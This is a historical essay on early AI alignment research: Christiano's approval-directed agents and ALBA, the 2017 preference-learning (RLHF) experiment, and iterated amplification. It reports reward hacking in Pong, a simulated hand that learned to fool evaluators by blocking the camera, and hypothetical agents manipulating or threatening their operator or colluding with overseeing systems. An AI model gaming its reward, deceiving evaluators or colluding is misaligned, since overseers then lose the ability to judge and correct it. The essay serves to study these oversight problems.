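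An evaluator can save human effort, and so can asking people only about the most informative cases. *Supervising AI Growth* (Davey, 2016), an article for the Future of Life Institute, reported Christiano's example of a phone that pings its owner during a call about a calendar event. The phone has never done anything comparable, so it cannot determine whether the ping was a good idea. It sends a record to an evaluator at Google, who asks the owner how he felt and decides whether the phone should interrupt calls in future.

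A third way is semi-supervised reinforcement learning, the research problem from the 2016 paper on accidents in machine learning. Christiano's scheme with A and B depends on it because the operator scores so few actions. The learners can still learn something from the unscored actions.

### The reward engineering problem

All these methods apply a person's judgments to more behavior, but the judgments have to be right. Christiano, following the researcher Daniel Dewey, wrote about the reward engineering problem, which is how to assign rewards so that an agent that learns to earn high rewards will also behave well. To make the problem feasible, he assumed that the overseer is smarter than the agent, makes good decisions, and can be asked any number of questions. Even with these assumptions, he found difficulties with each of the three basic approaches he knew.

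In the simplest approach, the overseer looks at what the agent did and rates it. Suppose the task is to draw an original picture, and the agent copies an existing one with a few changes. The agent has to look at only one picture to do this, but an overseer who wants to rule out copying has to consider every existing picture. Being smarter does not help her much, because only the agent knows how it produced the drawing.

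Researchers call this the informed oversight problem. *Informed oversight* (jessicat, 2016), a short reference entry, describes it as a serious obstacle to approval-directed agents and states it more formally. Let U(y) be how good an action y is by the overseer's standards, and R(y) the reward she gives for it. The agent looks for the action with the highest R(y). If the agent cannot predict any error in R(y) as an estimate of U(y), then pursuing the reward is equivalent to pursuing what the overseer wants. With the copied picture, the agent can predict an error because it knows that the overseer will mistake the copy for an original.

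Christiano's remedy was to let the overseer see how the agent arrived at its action. This is easy if the agent looked at a particular painting while drawing, and much harder if it had memorized the painting during training. He suggested training the agent to point out similarities between its picture and others it had seen. But an agent that admits to copying will get a lower rating, so training for good ratings works against training for honest explanations. He thought doing both would require a new approach.

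The overseer could also demonstrate the task for the agent to imitate. Christiano considered an overseer who stacks blocks into a tower quickly and knocks it over only 1 percent of the time. A clumsier agent would do best to stack slowly, but it never sees anyone do so. It is more likely to stack quickly and knock the tower over, because the overseer occasionally does that.

In the third approach, inverse reinforcement learning, the agent watches the overseer and infers the reward she seems to be pursuing. If she always builds perfect towers, the agent can't tell whether she would prefer a tall, shaky tower or a short, stable one. And if the inferred reward is a learned function that rates behavior, it can fail to detect that a picture was copied, just as a person can. Unless somebody solved this second problem, Christiano considered direct ratings more promising than inverse reinforcement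 learning. He called all three approaches promising and did not rank direct ratings above imitation.

### ALBA

The assumption that the overseer is smarter than the agent holds only while AI systems are weak. Christiano tried to preserve it as they improve with ALBA, his first full scheme for training an agent in this way. An overseer trains an agent weaker than herself, which requires a solution to the reward engineering problem. The two then work together, with more time to think, to oversee the next agent's training, and the cycle repeats.

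Each agent has to be weaker than its overseer, so every round of training loses some ability, and the overseer and agent have to gain more than that by working together. Suppose one number could measure ability, and an overseer at 10 trains an agent at 8. If the two together reach 13, they might train a second agent at 11. If they only reach 10, the second agent will be no better than the first, and the process will stall.

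In his slides, Christiano (2017) described the key challenge as producing a reward function. He listed three ways to train the first agent: expert feedback, imitation, and inverse reinforcement learning. The unsolved problems included how an expert can train even a weaker agent and how to make learning robust.

Christiano wrote a program implementing ALBA, whose main function is named "hopefully_aligned_agent" in the slides. In *alba*, his description of the code, he explained that the system was still theoretical. He had written the program to be precise about how ALBA would work, and ran it with mocked-up AI capabilities. He also admitted that it had "a number of deal-breaking problems".

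One critic thought ALBA might do well in practice but doubted that its basic concept made sense. ALBA assumes that an agent can become more capable and remain aligned, meaning that it still does what its overseers would want. To the critic, ALBA seemed unnecessarily complicated if the reward function was sound, although something like it might help to fix a faulty one. Christiano replied that it was reasonable to question his abstractions, and that they might well be where his entire approach breaks down.

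### Manipulation, collusion and lost performance

Training A to win the operator's approval may teach it to do so in unintended ways. In *Concrete approval-directed agents*, Christiano distinguished between attacks the operator can recover from and attacks she cannot. If A tries to deceive her, B or one of her assistants may expose the deception. But if A threatens her or takes control of her computer, she may register approval without consulting B.

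His main safeguard was to increase the systems' power gradually. Before dealing with A, the operator and her assistants would have dealt with many systems very slightly less powerful, and she could consult other systems about as powerful as A while judging its proposals. Christiano did not know how well this would work once AI systems were much more intelligent than their users. As alternatives, he suggested training systems to imitate people instead of seeking approval, or applying approval to an agent's internal reasoning, as in the 2014 post. Imitation would be difficult for tasks that machines can do better than people or can do only in a very inhuman way.

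A learner might also suspect that it was running in a simulation, where the "user" giving the scores might want something quite different from the real user. Christiano thought it far from clear that this would happen in actual systems.

In an earlier version of the scheme, the operator would pass the output of A and B through a watchdog, a filter slightly less intelligent than they were, before looking at it. Christiano removed the watchdog after realizing that A and B might implicitly communicate with it, so its lower intelligence guaranteed nothing. He thought this might be "a bad omen of surprises to come".

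Christiano did not discuss whether A and B might also collude with each other, though the operator depends on B to challenge A. The scoring discourages collusion, because B gives up a point whenever it ignores a fault that the operator would have confirmed. He also had each learner maximize the score of one output at a time, so B gains nothing by helping A now in return for help later. But this argument assumes training produces learners that follow their incentives closely, and nobody had tested whether it would.

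Christiano also expected the scheme to perform worse than the best existing systems in most areas, mainly because people have to understand what the agent proposes. His only remedy was further research, starting with how to train systems to explain themselves.

### Reasons for building it at once

Christiano nevertheless wanted to start building. He wrote that the scheme could be expressed in code "we could literally write today", which he considered unusual among scalable approaches to AI control. The hard part would be the learners A and B, which engineers could work on with standard methods. He also thought that many of the long-term challenges might appear as practical problems when people tried to make real systems work well.

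Christiano also saw concrete systems as a way to persuade other researchers. He thought mainstream AI researchers were unlikely to take up more abstract approaches unless they became convinced that the simpler ones had fatal problems at scale. A concrete system would let them examine that question. He called being able to build such systems already "almost a prerequisite" for studying the issue within the AI field of the time.

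In *Efficient feedback*, Christiano gave two reasons for making human feedback cheaper. He thought methods with more human involvement tend to be better for control, and cheaper feedback would help them compete with methods that need less involvement. The cost of feedback was also already an obstacle to research on control. These reasons are close to the claim that reward learning was planned as a first stage, because researchers had to make learning from human judgments affordable before they could experiment with anything more ambitious.

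In 2023, Christiano wrote that his first post on RLHF was from 2015, but he did not give its title. He cannot have meant the approval-directed agents post, which he published in December 2014. He probably meant *Efficient feedback*, because it describes a model that learns to predict human ratings and then trains another system, but copies of that post carry no date. The other candidates are *Concrete approval-directed agents*, which is also undated, and *Abstract approval-direction*, from about the end of 2015. He presented the ideas in all three as work on AI control, so which one he meant matters little for understanding his motive.

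Davey's article is firmer evidence of the timing because it appeared on 26 October 2016, eight months before the preference-learning experiment. Christiano told Davey that people could begin by giving feedback on a machine's most informative decisions. Once machines surpassed people at basically everything, people would need other AI systems to help evaluate them. One system would help people evaluate a more capable one, which would help them train a third. Christiano used a phone as his example to explain how people could control machines that understand the world better than they do.

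The posts fit the claim less well in their details. *Concrete approval-directed agents* includes AI assistants from the start, with no earlier stage in which people judge alone. In ALBA, reward learning is part of every round, so it is more a permanent component than a first step. Christiano had also not settled on human feedback as the only way to train the first agent. But he did not expect his designs to survive unchanged, and wrote that getting the concrete scheme to work would involve changing it so radically that the result would probably have nothing in common with the original.

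## The 2017 experiment on learning from human preferences

In his posts on AI control, Christiano had argued for reducing the amount of human feedback needed for training, but he had not reported training an agent this way. In June 2017 he and five co-authors from OpenAI and DeepMind published an experiment in which agents learned to play Atari games and move simulated robots without seeing a score. The agents' only information about the goal came from people who watched pairs of short video clips and chose the better one.

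Christiano and colleagues wanted a method that non-experts could use, that would scale to large problems, and that would take little of people's time. They also wanted it to work on tasks where people can recognize good behavior but may not be able to demonstrate it. For example, anyone can see whether a simulated one-legged robot has done a backflip, even though nobody can show it how. The method is limited because it assumes that a person can tell whether behavior is good by watching it.

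### Three processes running at once

The system consists of two neural networks: a policy and a reward model, which the researchers called the reward predictor. Three processes run in parallel:

1. The policy acts in the game or simulation, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts it to increase the total reward that the reward model predicts.
2. The system selects pairs of clips from the agent's recent behavior, each between one and two seconds long, and sends them to a person to compare.
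3. A supervised learning algorithm adjusts the reward model to fit the comparisons collected so far.

As the policy improves, it produces new kinds of clips. People's answers about those clips change the reward model, which the policy then learns from.

The person can choose the left clip, the right clip, "tie" or "can't tell". The system treats a tie as half a vote for each clip and discards pairs marked "can't tell". Christiano and his co-authors asked for comparisons because they found that people were more consistent when comparing clips than when scoring them. They also tested different clip lengths. With very short clips, people spent most of their time working out what was going on, while longer clips took more time to watch and taught the model less per frame.

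### From choices to rewards

A person's choice between two clips is not yet a reward. The reward model has to assign a number to every moment of the agent's behavior, and nobody ever tells it what those numbers should be. The researchers connected the two with a formula for the probability that a person prefers one clip to another. If R₁ is the sum of the predicted rewards over the first clip and R₂ is the sum over the second, then

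P(person prefers clip 1) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)).

Statisticians call this the Bradley–Terry model. Christiano and colleagues compared it to the Elo ratings used in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings estimates how likely each is to win.

Suppose the predicted rewards add up to 2 for the first clip and 1 for the second. Since exp(2) is about 7.39 and exp(1) about 2.72, the model gives the first clip a probability of being preferred of 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or about 73 percent. Only the difference between the sums matters, so sums of 12 and 11 would give the same probability. Because the comparisons don't determine the overall level of the rewards, the researchers rescaled the model's output to have an average of zero and a fixed spread.

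Training consists of adjusting the reward model so that it gives high probabilities to the choices people actually made. For each comparison, the loss, or penalty, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the person's choice:

loss = −[μ₁ log P(clip 1 preferred) + μ₂ log P(clip 2 preferred)].

Here μ₁ is 1 and μ₂ is 0 if the person chose the first clip, the reverse if they chose the second, and both are one half for a tie. In the example, the penalty is about 0.31 if the person chose the first clip and about 1.31 if they chose the second. A surprising answer therefore changes the model more than an expected one. Over many comparisons, training can pick out events that the preferred clips have in common, even though no label marks which moment made a clip better.

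This formula implies that people almost never choose the wrong clip when the other is much better. With sums of 10 and 0, the chance of choosing the worse clip is about 1 in 22,000, so pressing the wrong key produces a penalty of 10. But people make such slips at a fairly constant rate, however obvious the answer is. The researchers therefore assumed that 10 percent of answers are random. The probability in the first example then becomes 0.9 × 0.73 + 0.1 × 0.5, or about 71 percent, and the penalty for the wrong key in the second falls from 10 to about 3.

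### Choosing which clips to show

The reward model was an ensemble of three predictors, each trained on a different random sample of the comparisons. The system put their outputs on the same scale and averaged them. To choose which comparisons to request, it drew ten times as many pairs of clips as it needed and showed people the pairs on which the predictors disagreed most. If the predictors give probabilities of 90, 50 and 20 percent that a person will prefer the left clip, the person's answer will show that at least one of them is wrong. If all three give 50 percent, the clips may be equally good.

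Christiano and colleagues called this a crude approximation. When they chose pairs at random instead, the agents learned better on some tasks. The timing of the comparisons also mattered. In the robot tasks, the researchers collected a quarter of the comparisons at the start, from an untrained policy, and then requested them less and less often as training went on. This gave the agent a usable reward early and left some comparisons for the new situations it would reach later.

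### Results on robots

The researchers first tested the method on tasks that already had a reward formula. They hid the formula from the agent and used it only to measure how well the agent had learned. Eight of the tasks involved simulated robots, which had to run, hop, swim, reach for a point or balance a pendulum. For each task the researchers compared three kinds of training:

- training on 700 comparisons by a person;
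- training on 350, 700 or 1,400 comparisons by a simulated rater, which always preferred the clip with the higher true reward;
- ordinary reinforcement learning with the true reward.

With 700 comparisons, the agents nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on all eight tasks, though training was less stable. With 1,400 simulated comparisons, they did slightly better than agents that had the true reward. The researchers suggested that the learned reward may be easier to learn from because it gives credit for behavior that usually comes before a success as well as the success itself.

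Depending on the task, human answers ranged from half as useful as simulated ones to equally useful. The exception was a task with a robot called Ant, where human answers were clearly more useful, apparently because the researchers had told people to prefer clips in which the robot was standing upright. These comparisons are rough because each result with human feedback comes from a single run, while the others are averages of five, and because one of the authors supplied the feedback on two of the eight tasks.

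Most of the raters were contractors who did not know how the algorithm worked. Their instructions told them to pick the clip in which "better things happen" and to consider only what they saw in it. The researchers also removed the standard reward penalty for large forces at a robot's joints, because people watching a video cannot see those forces. Removing this part of the goal was reasonable in a test of whether an agent can learn from people's choices, but it means these tasks provide little evidence about overseeing behavior whose faults people cannot see.

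### Results on Atari games

The Atari tests were harder. People answered 5,500 questions for each of seven games, after playing that game for five minutes. The researchers blacked out the score on the screen so that the agent couldn't learn to read it.

With the simulated rater, agents did nearly as well as with ordinary reinforcement learning on BeamRider and Pong. They learned more slowly on Seaquest and Qbert, and never caught up on Space Invaders and Breakout. Human feedback usually worked about as well as simulated feedback or slightly worse, and often about as well as simulated feedback with 40 percent fewer answers. This comparison is also rough, because Christiano and his co-authors gave inconsistent figures for the number of simulated answers, at most 1,400 in one place and 3,300 in another.

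On Qbert, the agent trained by people never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of the game are confusing. In DeepMind's announcement, Leike and colleagues wrote that on Qbert and Breakout the system "failed to work at all". Human feedback did best on Enduro, a racing game in which the player has to overtake other cars. An agent exploring at random rarely overtakes anything, so the true reward gives it little to learn from. The raters also preferred clips in which the agent was getting closer to the next car but had not yet passed it. The agent trained on their answers beat the one trained on the true reward with the same algorithm.

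Leike and his co-authors described the Enduro result as superhuman. The agent drove better than people do, but its human trainers could easily tell which of two clips showed better driving. Supervising it was much easier than supervising a system whose work people cannot evaluate, though one could describe both as human oversight of a superhuman agent.

### A backflip and other new behaviors

Christiano and colleagues saw the method's real purpose as learning tasks that have no reward formula. They trained a one-legged robot to do a series of backflips, landing upright each time, with about 900 comparisons in less than an hour. With 800 comparisons, they taught another robot to run on one leg. With about 1,300, an agent playing Enduro learned to stay level with other cars instead of passing them, though changes in the background disrupted this behavior. The researchers gave the feedback themselves.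 Because there was no score, they judged the results by eye.

For comparison, OpenAI researchers took the usual approach and spent two hours writing a reward formula for the backflip, which combined the robot's rotation, height and speed. The robot trained with the formula did flip, but less elegantly than the one that had learned from human choices. This is only one example, and the formula might have improved with more effort, but it shows why using a person's judgment can take less work than writing a formula, even for a behavior that is easy to describe.

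The experiment also made human feedback affordable. The researchers estimated that the reward model cut the human interaction needed by a factor of about a thousand. Training an Atari agent took about a day and cost $25 in computing, while 5,000 comparisons took about five hours and would cost $36 at the US minimum wage. Since people's time now cost about as much as computing, the researchers saw diminishing returns in reducing the amount of feedback further. Leike and his co-authors still thought that several hundred to several thousand comparisons was too many for real-world problems. Still, the experiment was strong evidence that a little feedback could train an agent on tasks that people can judge. Amodei and Christiano had called the problem of training agents with limited feedback "scalable oversight" in 2016.

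### When the feedback stopped

The researchers also tested what happens when people answer questions only at the start of training. The reward model then learns from the behavior of an unskilled agent and later has to score a much more skilled one. On Pong, the reward model sometimes captured only part of the goal, and the agent learned to avoid losing points but not to try to win them. This led to extremely long rallies.

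Leike and colleagues called this reward hacking and explained how it arises. As the agent keeps exploring, it reaches situations on which nobody has given feedback. The reward model has to estimate the reward there, and where the estimate is too high, the policy learns to seek out those situations. If people are still comparing clips, they can mark such behavior down, which corrects the reward model's estimate. Leike and colleagues called the ability to spot and correct unwanted behavior a crucial part of any safety system.

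This finding shows that a reward model can only partly stand in for a person. The model saves most of the person's work while the agent is learning, but someone has to keep checking it as the agent changes. The remedy also depends on the person noticing that something is wrong, which is easy when the problem is an endless rally in Pong.

### The hand that only seemed to grasp

OpenAI's announcement, though not the paper, described a failure that was harder to notice. The researchers were training a simulated robot hand to grasp an object, and the people comparing clips saw the scene through a single camera. The hand learned to place itself between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping the object. OpenAI wrote that some agents could learn "policies that trick the evaluators", and that the algorithm could be only as good as the evaluator's sense of what looks correct.

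Unlike in Pong, where the reward model's predictions no longer matched what people would have said, the reward model in the grasping task could predict people's choices perfectly and still reward the wrong behavior, because the people were mistaken. More comparisons of the same kind would have strengthened the mistake. This required no intent to deceive on the agent's part. Training reinforced whatever people approved of, and from that camera angle they approved of a hand in front of the object as much as a real grasp.

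OpenAI's researchers solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the picture, which made depth easier to judge. They left the learning algorithm unchanged. The lines were a very simple form of the help that Christiano had wanted AI assistants to give overseers. But the researchers could think of them only because they understood the task and knew what a real grasp looks like. By June 2017, then, they had encountered the problem of misled evaluators on a task where it was still easy to fix.

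### What the authors said the method was for

Christiano and colleagues first justified their work by its usefulness. Reinforcement learning had recently succeeded on problems with a clear reward, and they hoped to extend it to the many tasks whose goals are complex or hard to specify. Their second reason was the danger of reward hacking, which they connected with recent concerns about AI systems whose objectives do not match human values. For those concerns they cited the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell's article "Should we fear supersmart robots?", and the 2016 paper on accidents by Amodei and colleagues.

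Bostrom and Russell were writing about machines more intelligent than people, so the authors did have such machines in mind. They wrote that being able to communicate people's real objectives to an agent would be "a significant step towards addressing these concerns". This claim is about giving an agent the right goal, and it does not address what happens when people can no longer tell whether the agent is achieving it. The authors end the paper with the same two aims, calling the results a step towards practical applications and hoping that powerful systems will one day serve complex human values.

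The two laboratories emphasized safety more when they addressed the public. Before describing the experiment, Leike and colleagues wrote about DeepMind's technical safety team and its collaboration with OpenAI. They said a central question was how people can tell a system what they want and don't want it to do. OpenAI presented the work as representative of its safety team's research and said the two organizations planned to keep working together on long-term AI safety.

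In August 2017, OpenAI released RL-Teacher, a version of the software that anyone could use. It included a reward predictor, an example agent and a web page on which people could compare clips. The announcement, *Gathering human feedback*, described the technique as "developed as a step towards safe AI systems" and added that it also applies to other problems where rewards are hard to specify. This is the clearest short statement of purpose from the time, and it presents safety as the reason for developing the method and wider usefulness as a further benefit. However, OpenAI was describing its own motives, and it did so after the method had worked.

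Neither the paper nor any of the three announcements mentions a commercial product, amplification, or any other plan for AI systems to help the people giving feedback. For future work, Leike and his co-authors suggested reducing the amount of feedback needed and letting people give it in ordinary language. Neither omission is strong evidence, since researchers don't usually put business plans in a conference paper, and Christiano had published a plan for increasingly capable overseers before the experiment. But someone who read only these four texts would have no reason to think that reward learning was the first stage of a scheme for supervising superhuman systems, or that it was meant for a chatbot.

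### Amodei's account that summer

Amodei discussed the experiment further the following month in an interview with Wiblin (2017), *Dario Amodei on OpenAI and how AI will change the world*. OpenAI was then a nonprofit with about 55 employees, and its safety team was Amodei and Christiano, with a third person about to join. Amodei placed the experiment "on the reward hacking, scalable supervision side of things". By scalable supervision he meant the 2016 problem that people have too little time to give feedback. He did not describe the experiment as a way to supervise work that people cannot judge.

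Amodei's examples of goals too complicated for a formula were holding a good conversation and being an effective personal assistant that makes a person's life easier without leaking private information to their boss. Companies later used RLHF to train products that do these things, but in 2017 Amodei was using the examples to explain why reward formulas fail and why this matters for safety. He did not say that OpenAI planned to build an assistant.

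He said the experiment had made a little progress on one safety problem. The method still had to scale, he said, and there were other problems, such as AI systems tricking people.

### An inherited technique

One could object that the safety motive was superficial and that this was ordinary machine-learning research. Christiano and colleagues acknowledged that others had already trained agents on human preferences. They wrote that their algorithm follows the same basic approach as earlier work by Riad Akrour and his co-authors, and that their way of asking for feedback closely follows work by Aaron Wilson and others. Their own contribution was scale, which they saw as part of a recent trend towards applying reward learning to large neural networks.

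The 2017 method closely resembles earlier work by Akrour, Schoenauer and colleagues. Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2012), in *APRIL*, were interested in swarms of robots, for which even an expert can hardly write a reward formula or demonstrate the right behavior. In their method, the robot demonstrates a behavior, the expert says whether it is better than the best one so far, and the robot updates its model of the expert's preferences before trying something new. They chose each demonstration to make the expert's answer as informative as possible, and found that a couple of dozen rankings were enough on two simple test problems. Akrour, Schoenauer and colleagues (2014), in *Programming by Feedback*, presented this interaction as a new way of programming, in which the user only has to say which of two results is better. They allowed for mistakes by the user but assumed that mistakes stop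 once the difference in quality is large enough, whereas the 2017 formula allows for some random answers however large the difference is.

Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli, in *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries*, had asked an expert to compare pairs of short runs, to find a good policy with as few questions as possible. Both runs in a pair started from the same situation, which makes them easier to compare. The 2017 team could not reset its games and robots this way, so people had to compare clips that began differently. Wilson's team had also tested its method only with simulated answers.

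The idea of a model that predicts human feedback is older still. In *TAMER*, Knox and Stone (2008) had people score an agent's moves in the game Tetris. The agent learned to predict the scores and chose the moves with the highest predictions, and by its third game it was clearing more than 50 lines on average. Christiano later gave nearly the same rule to Arthur, his approval-directed agent. Knox and Stone wanted agents to learn faster. *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) gives the example of driving or investing, where every failed attempt by a learning agent costs money. Because two groups can arrive at almost the same technique for quite different reasons, the technique alone does not show why a group developed it.

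The objection is right about where the method came from, but that doesn't settle why these six people took it up. A method that learns from judgments is equally useful to someone programming a swarm of robots and to someone who expects AI systems to become very powerful. The first person sees being unable to write down a reward as an inconvenience, while the second sees it as a danger, because the system may pursue whatever formula people managed to write.

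The safety purpose could also explain why the 2017 team wanted to scale up. Akrour and colleagues had assumed in their algorithms that a behavior's value is a simple weighted sum of its features, and the 2017 team noted that this earlier work had been tested only on small sets of discrete options or with at most four degrees of freedom. Safety researchers who wanted to know whether human judgment could guide advanced AI needed a method that worked with large neural networks and much more complex behavior. Researchers with no interest in safety also had good reasons to want such a method, so the choice to scale up does not by itself show a safety motive. Better evidence comes from what the team wrote and said at the time, and from Christiano's earlier posts on reducing the human effort that feedback requires. Christiano did not explain his motives more fully until 2023.

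Amodei thought the same research could serve both purposes. *Conversation with Dario Amodei*, a set of notes published on 4 July 2017, records his view that safety research should be worth doing as machine learning even for people who don't care about long-term safety. Working on real tasks shows researchers whether their ideas succeed, which long chains of abstract reasoning do not. He feared that research on prediction and action would get far ahead of research on goals, leaving people with little practice in specifying complex goals by the time they built a very capable system. He gave the 2017 experiment as an example of the work needed to catch up.

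The interviewer asked why anyone should do this work for altruistic reasons, since industry also wants its systems to do what people intend. Amodei answered that the work is useful in the short run but more useful in the long run, so companies will tend to invest too little in it. On this view, commercial usefulness would not count against a safety motive, and a later product would not show that the motive had been commercial from the start.

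Amodei told Wiblin that a few of his colleagues at OpenAI had recognized the experiment as the concrete safety work he had been promising, while others saw only machine learning with no connection to artificial general intelligence (AGI). He accepted that the doubters might be right if the most advanced systems were eventually built so differently that the method no longer mattered. In the meantime, he said, he and his co-authors would try to write another paper explaining how they thought this line of work would become relevant to AGI.

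## Iterated amplification: training signals for tasks people cannot judge

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposed a method for tasks that the preference-learning experiment could not cover. It appeared in October 2018, sixteen months after that experiment, which Christiano and Amodei had also worked on. In the method, called iterated amplification, a person trains a model with help from several copies of that same model. It uses the same cycle as ALBA, but this time Christiano had trained real models with it. Amodei had said in 2017 that he wanted to write a paper on how learning from preferences would become relevant to AGI, and this one fits that description fairly well.

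### Who can supply the signal

Any training method needs a signal that tells the model how well it is doing. Christiano and colleagues sorted problems by where that signal could come from, and gave an example of each kind:

| | Algorithmic signal | Human signal | Beyond human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised learning | Learning data structures | Image classification | Long-term prediction |
| Reinforcement learning | Playing games | Driving "well" | Designing a transit system |

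A program can keep score in a game, and a person can label a picture or judge a stretch of driving, but nobody can reliably judge a plan for a city's transit system by looking at it. People might find out how good the plan is after running the system for ten years, but a model cannot learn from feedback that takes that long to arrive.

RLHF belongs in the lower row of the middle column, where the paper cites the 2017 experiment. Christiano and Amodei therefore classed their own earlier method as one for tasks that people can judge. They knew of no general method for the right-hand column and offered amplification to fill the gap.

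*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (2018) gives two reasons for wanting a training signal for tasks people cannot judge. The first is usefulness, since machine learning could then take on tasks that it could not yet learn. The second is safety, since developers who cannot measure what they want tend to train on a substitute, which invites reward hacking. For example, a system trained to raise users' reported satisfaction, because its developers cannot measure long-term benefit to society, may learn to keep up false appearances or manipulate users into giving high ratings. OpenAI's announcement, *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018), puts safety first and calls the method "an AI safety technique" in its opening sentence. Neither text mentions a product, and the new tasks they had in view were ones like economic policy and the security of large computer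 networks.

### How the training works

Iterated amplification trains a model, X, to answer questions with the help of a person, H. When a question is too hard for H, H splits it into smaller questions, passes these to copies of X, and combines the answers. H and the copies of X together form an amplified overseer, written Amplify^H(X). X then learns from this overseer as it would ordinarily learn from H alone.

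Four processes run at the same time:

1. The system draws a question. H asks a subquestion that would help, a copy of X answers it, and H asks another, up to a fixed number. H then answers the original question, and the system records every step.
2. A second model, H′, learns from these records to imitate H, both in choosing subquestions and in combining the answers.
3. H′ takes H's place and works through many more questions with the help of X, which produces a large set of questions with answers.
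4. X learns to give those answers directly, in one step.

H′ saves human labor much as the 2017 reward model did, but it imitates how a person splits questions and combines the answers rather than predicting which behavior a person would prefer. H′ has to keep learning throughout training because X's answers change as X improves, and H responds to them differently.

At the start X answers at random, so H gets no useful help and can answer only the easiest questions. X learns to answer those. H can then split slightly harder questions into easy ones that X gets right. X learns to answer the harder questions too, and the process repeats. The amplified overseer is always a little better than X alone. If everything works, X ends up approximating an enormous team of people, each of whom handles one small part of a problem.

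X sees only the questions and the final answers, so it never learns to do the splitting itself and may find a quite different way of getting from one to the other. Christiano and his coauthors considered this flexibility important because solving the pieces of a problem separately is often much less efficient than treating the problem as a whole.

DeepMind had trained its game-playing program AlphaZero in a similar cycle. The program searched ahead from a position to find better moves than its network would have picked without searching, and the network then learned to pick those moves directly. AlphaZero's training was also corrected by the results of games, which are determined by the rules, but amplification has no such outside measure of success. What counts as a good answer depends entirely on how H splits the question and combines the parts, which usually involves value judgments as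 well as facts. Nothing else in the training will correct H's mistakes in these steps.

### Eight applications of a permutation

The simplest test problem uses a permutation, a rule that rearranges a set of items. Suppose the rule sends 1 to 4, 4 to 2, 2 to 7, 7 to 5, and 5 back to 1. The question is where 1 ends up after applying the rule eight times.

H asks X where 1 ends up after four applications, and X answers 5. H then asks where 5 ends up after four applications, and X answers 7. H therefore gives 7 as the answer to the original question. Writing σ for the rule, H has used the fact that

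σ⁸(x) = σ⁴(σ⁴(x)).

X is given the whole rule, which H never needs to see, and learns from this example that applying the rule to 1 eight times gives 7. X could answer the questions about four applications because it had learned to answer them earlier in the same way, from pairs of questions about two applications. H can answer questions about two applications without X, because H can look up where the rule sends any single item, and these lookups are always correct. An odd number of applications takes one extra lookup.

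Someone who used this scheme to split 32 applications down to single ones would need 32 lookups. In training, each question is split only once, because X can already answer the two halves.

### Results on five toy tasks

Christiano and colleagues tested the method on five problems of this kind, with up to 64 items or definitions in each. They replaced the person with a short program that always splits questions correctly, and counted how often the training had to consult it:

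| Task | What the model has to answer | Times consulted |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation powering | Where does an item end up after up to 63 applications? | 7,000 |
| Expression evaluation | What is the value of a variable that other variables define? | 6,000 |
| Wildcard search | What do a function's values add up to over all inputs that match a pattern? | 10,000 |
| Union find | Which label belongs to the group that contains a given point? | 20,000 |
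| Shortest path | How many steps lead from one point in a network to another? | 24,000 |

For comparison, they trained models on the correct answers by ordinary supervised learning. Amplification learned all five tasks without seeing a correct answer to the full questions, and was at worst modestly slower than supervised learning. They had hoped only to come close to supervised learning with less information, and they succeeded.

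The methods differed most in how much they needed from the expert. Supervised learning took tens of millions of correct answers, whereas amplification took thousands or tens of thousands of examples of how to split a question. If a person had to supply the examples, amplification would be expensive but supervised learning would be prohibitively so. Amplification needed fewer examples because splitting a question is much simpler than answering it. Christiano and his coauthors expected the same to hold for realistic tasks, though they thought that imitating how a person splits those tasks might take a good language model and far more examples.

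Amplification also needed about twice as much computation per question, because it had to produce its own training answers. The system called X and H′ three to ten times for each answer. A second machine produced the answers in parallel, so overall training time did not increase.

The experiment shows that a model can learn from a target that keeps changing as the model improves. This was uncertain beforehand, because early mistakes could have compounded. But each of the five tasks has a known, exact way of splitting every question, which the researchers wrote into the program. They acknowledged that their results did not show whether people can split up interesting real problems, or whether a model could learn the messy ways people would do it. They also had to choose training questions that covered every subquestion H might ask, which is easy for permutations but hard for transit systems.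 OpenAI wrote that it had not yet involved a person in the training but planned to, and it later did so in its work on summarizing books.

### Where the reward model fits

X learned by copying the amplified overseer's answers, so these experiments used no reward model or reinforcement learning. Christiano and colleagues listed this as one of their simplifications. In many important applications, they wrote, "we suspect that we would learn a reward function" from the amplified overseer and then train X to maximize it.

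That would keep every part of the 2017 RLHF method and use amplification to improve the judgments that go into it. In the transit example, X would propose designs for a network. A person would compare them with the help of copies of X, some estimating costs, some forecasting how many people would travel on each route, and some looking for risks. A reward model would learn to predict the resulting judgments, and reinforcement learning would train X to produce designs that the reward model scores highly. The improved X would then help the person judge the next designs.

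This is the clearest statement in these documents that reward learning is a component of a larger scheme for overseeing work beyond human ability, but it is only one sentence in a list of simplifications, and it is hedged with the word "suspect". Imitation remained an alternative, as it had been in Christiano's earlier posts. Christiano was more definite when he spoke about the scheme in 2018. He described a team of AI systems that evaluates what a slightly more capable system has done, and said that this evaluation would be the reward signal for training the more capable system. OpenAI also connected the two projects, writing that amplification builds on its human-feedback work "by implementing a reward prediction system". That description of the published experiment is puzzling, because the closest thing to a reward predictor in it is H′, which predicts a person's steps, not ratings.

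The statement dates from after the 2017 experiment, so the authors may have thought of the connection only after RLHF worked. This is unlikely for Christiano, because his slides from January 2017 already outlined the same cycle, with a reward function as its key challenge. The evidence about Amodei is weaker, because in the summer of 2017 he described the experiment as a way of coping with scarce feedback. Three of the other four authors, Leike, Martic and Legg, published a related plan called recursive reward modeling a month after the amplification paper.

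### Can people split hard problems?

Amplification depends on the assumption that a person coordinating several copies of X can do better than a single copy. *Factored Cognition*, by Ought, a research organization that studied this assumption, illustrates it with a person who has 15 minutes to work on a problem and can hand parts of it to 100 equally capable assistants, each of whom also has 100 assistants. Such a group could clearly do more than one person, and Ought asked which tasks, if any, the group still could not do.

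Some tasks may require intuitive flashes of insight that nobody can assemble from parts. Hubinger (2020) wrote in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* that, with unlimited training, amplification would produce a model that answers as a huge tree of people would, each consulting the people below. If hard problems need such insights and the tree cannot reproduce them, the resulting AI will be less capable than systems trained in other ways. This would also affect safety, because developers would have a reason to use those other systems.

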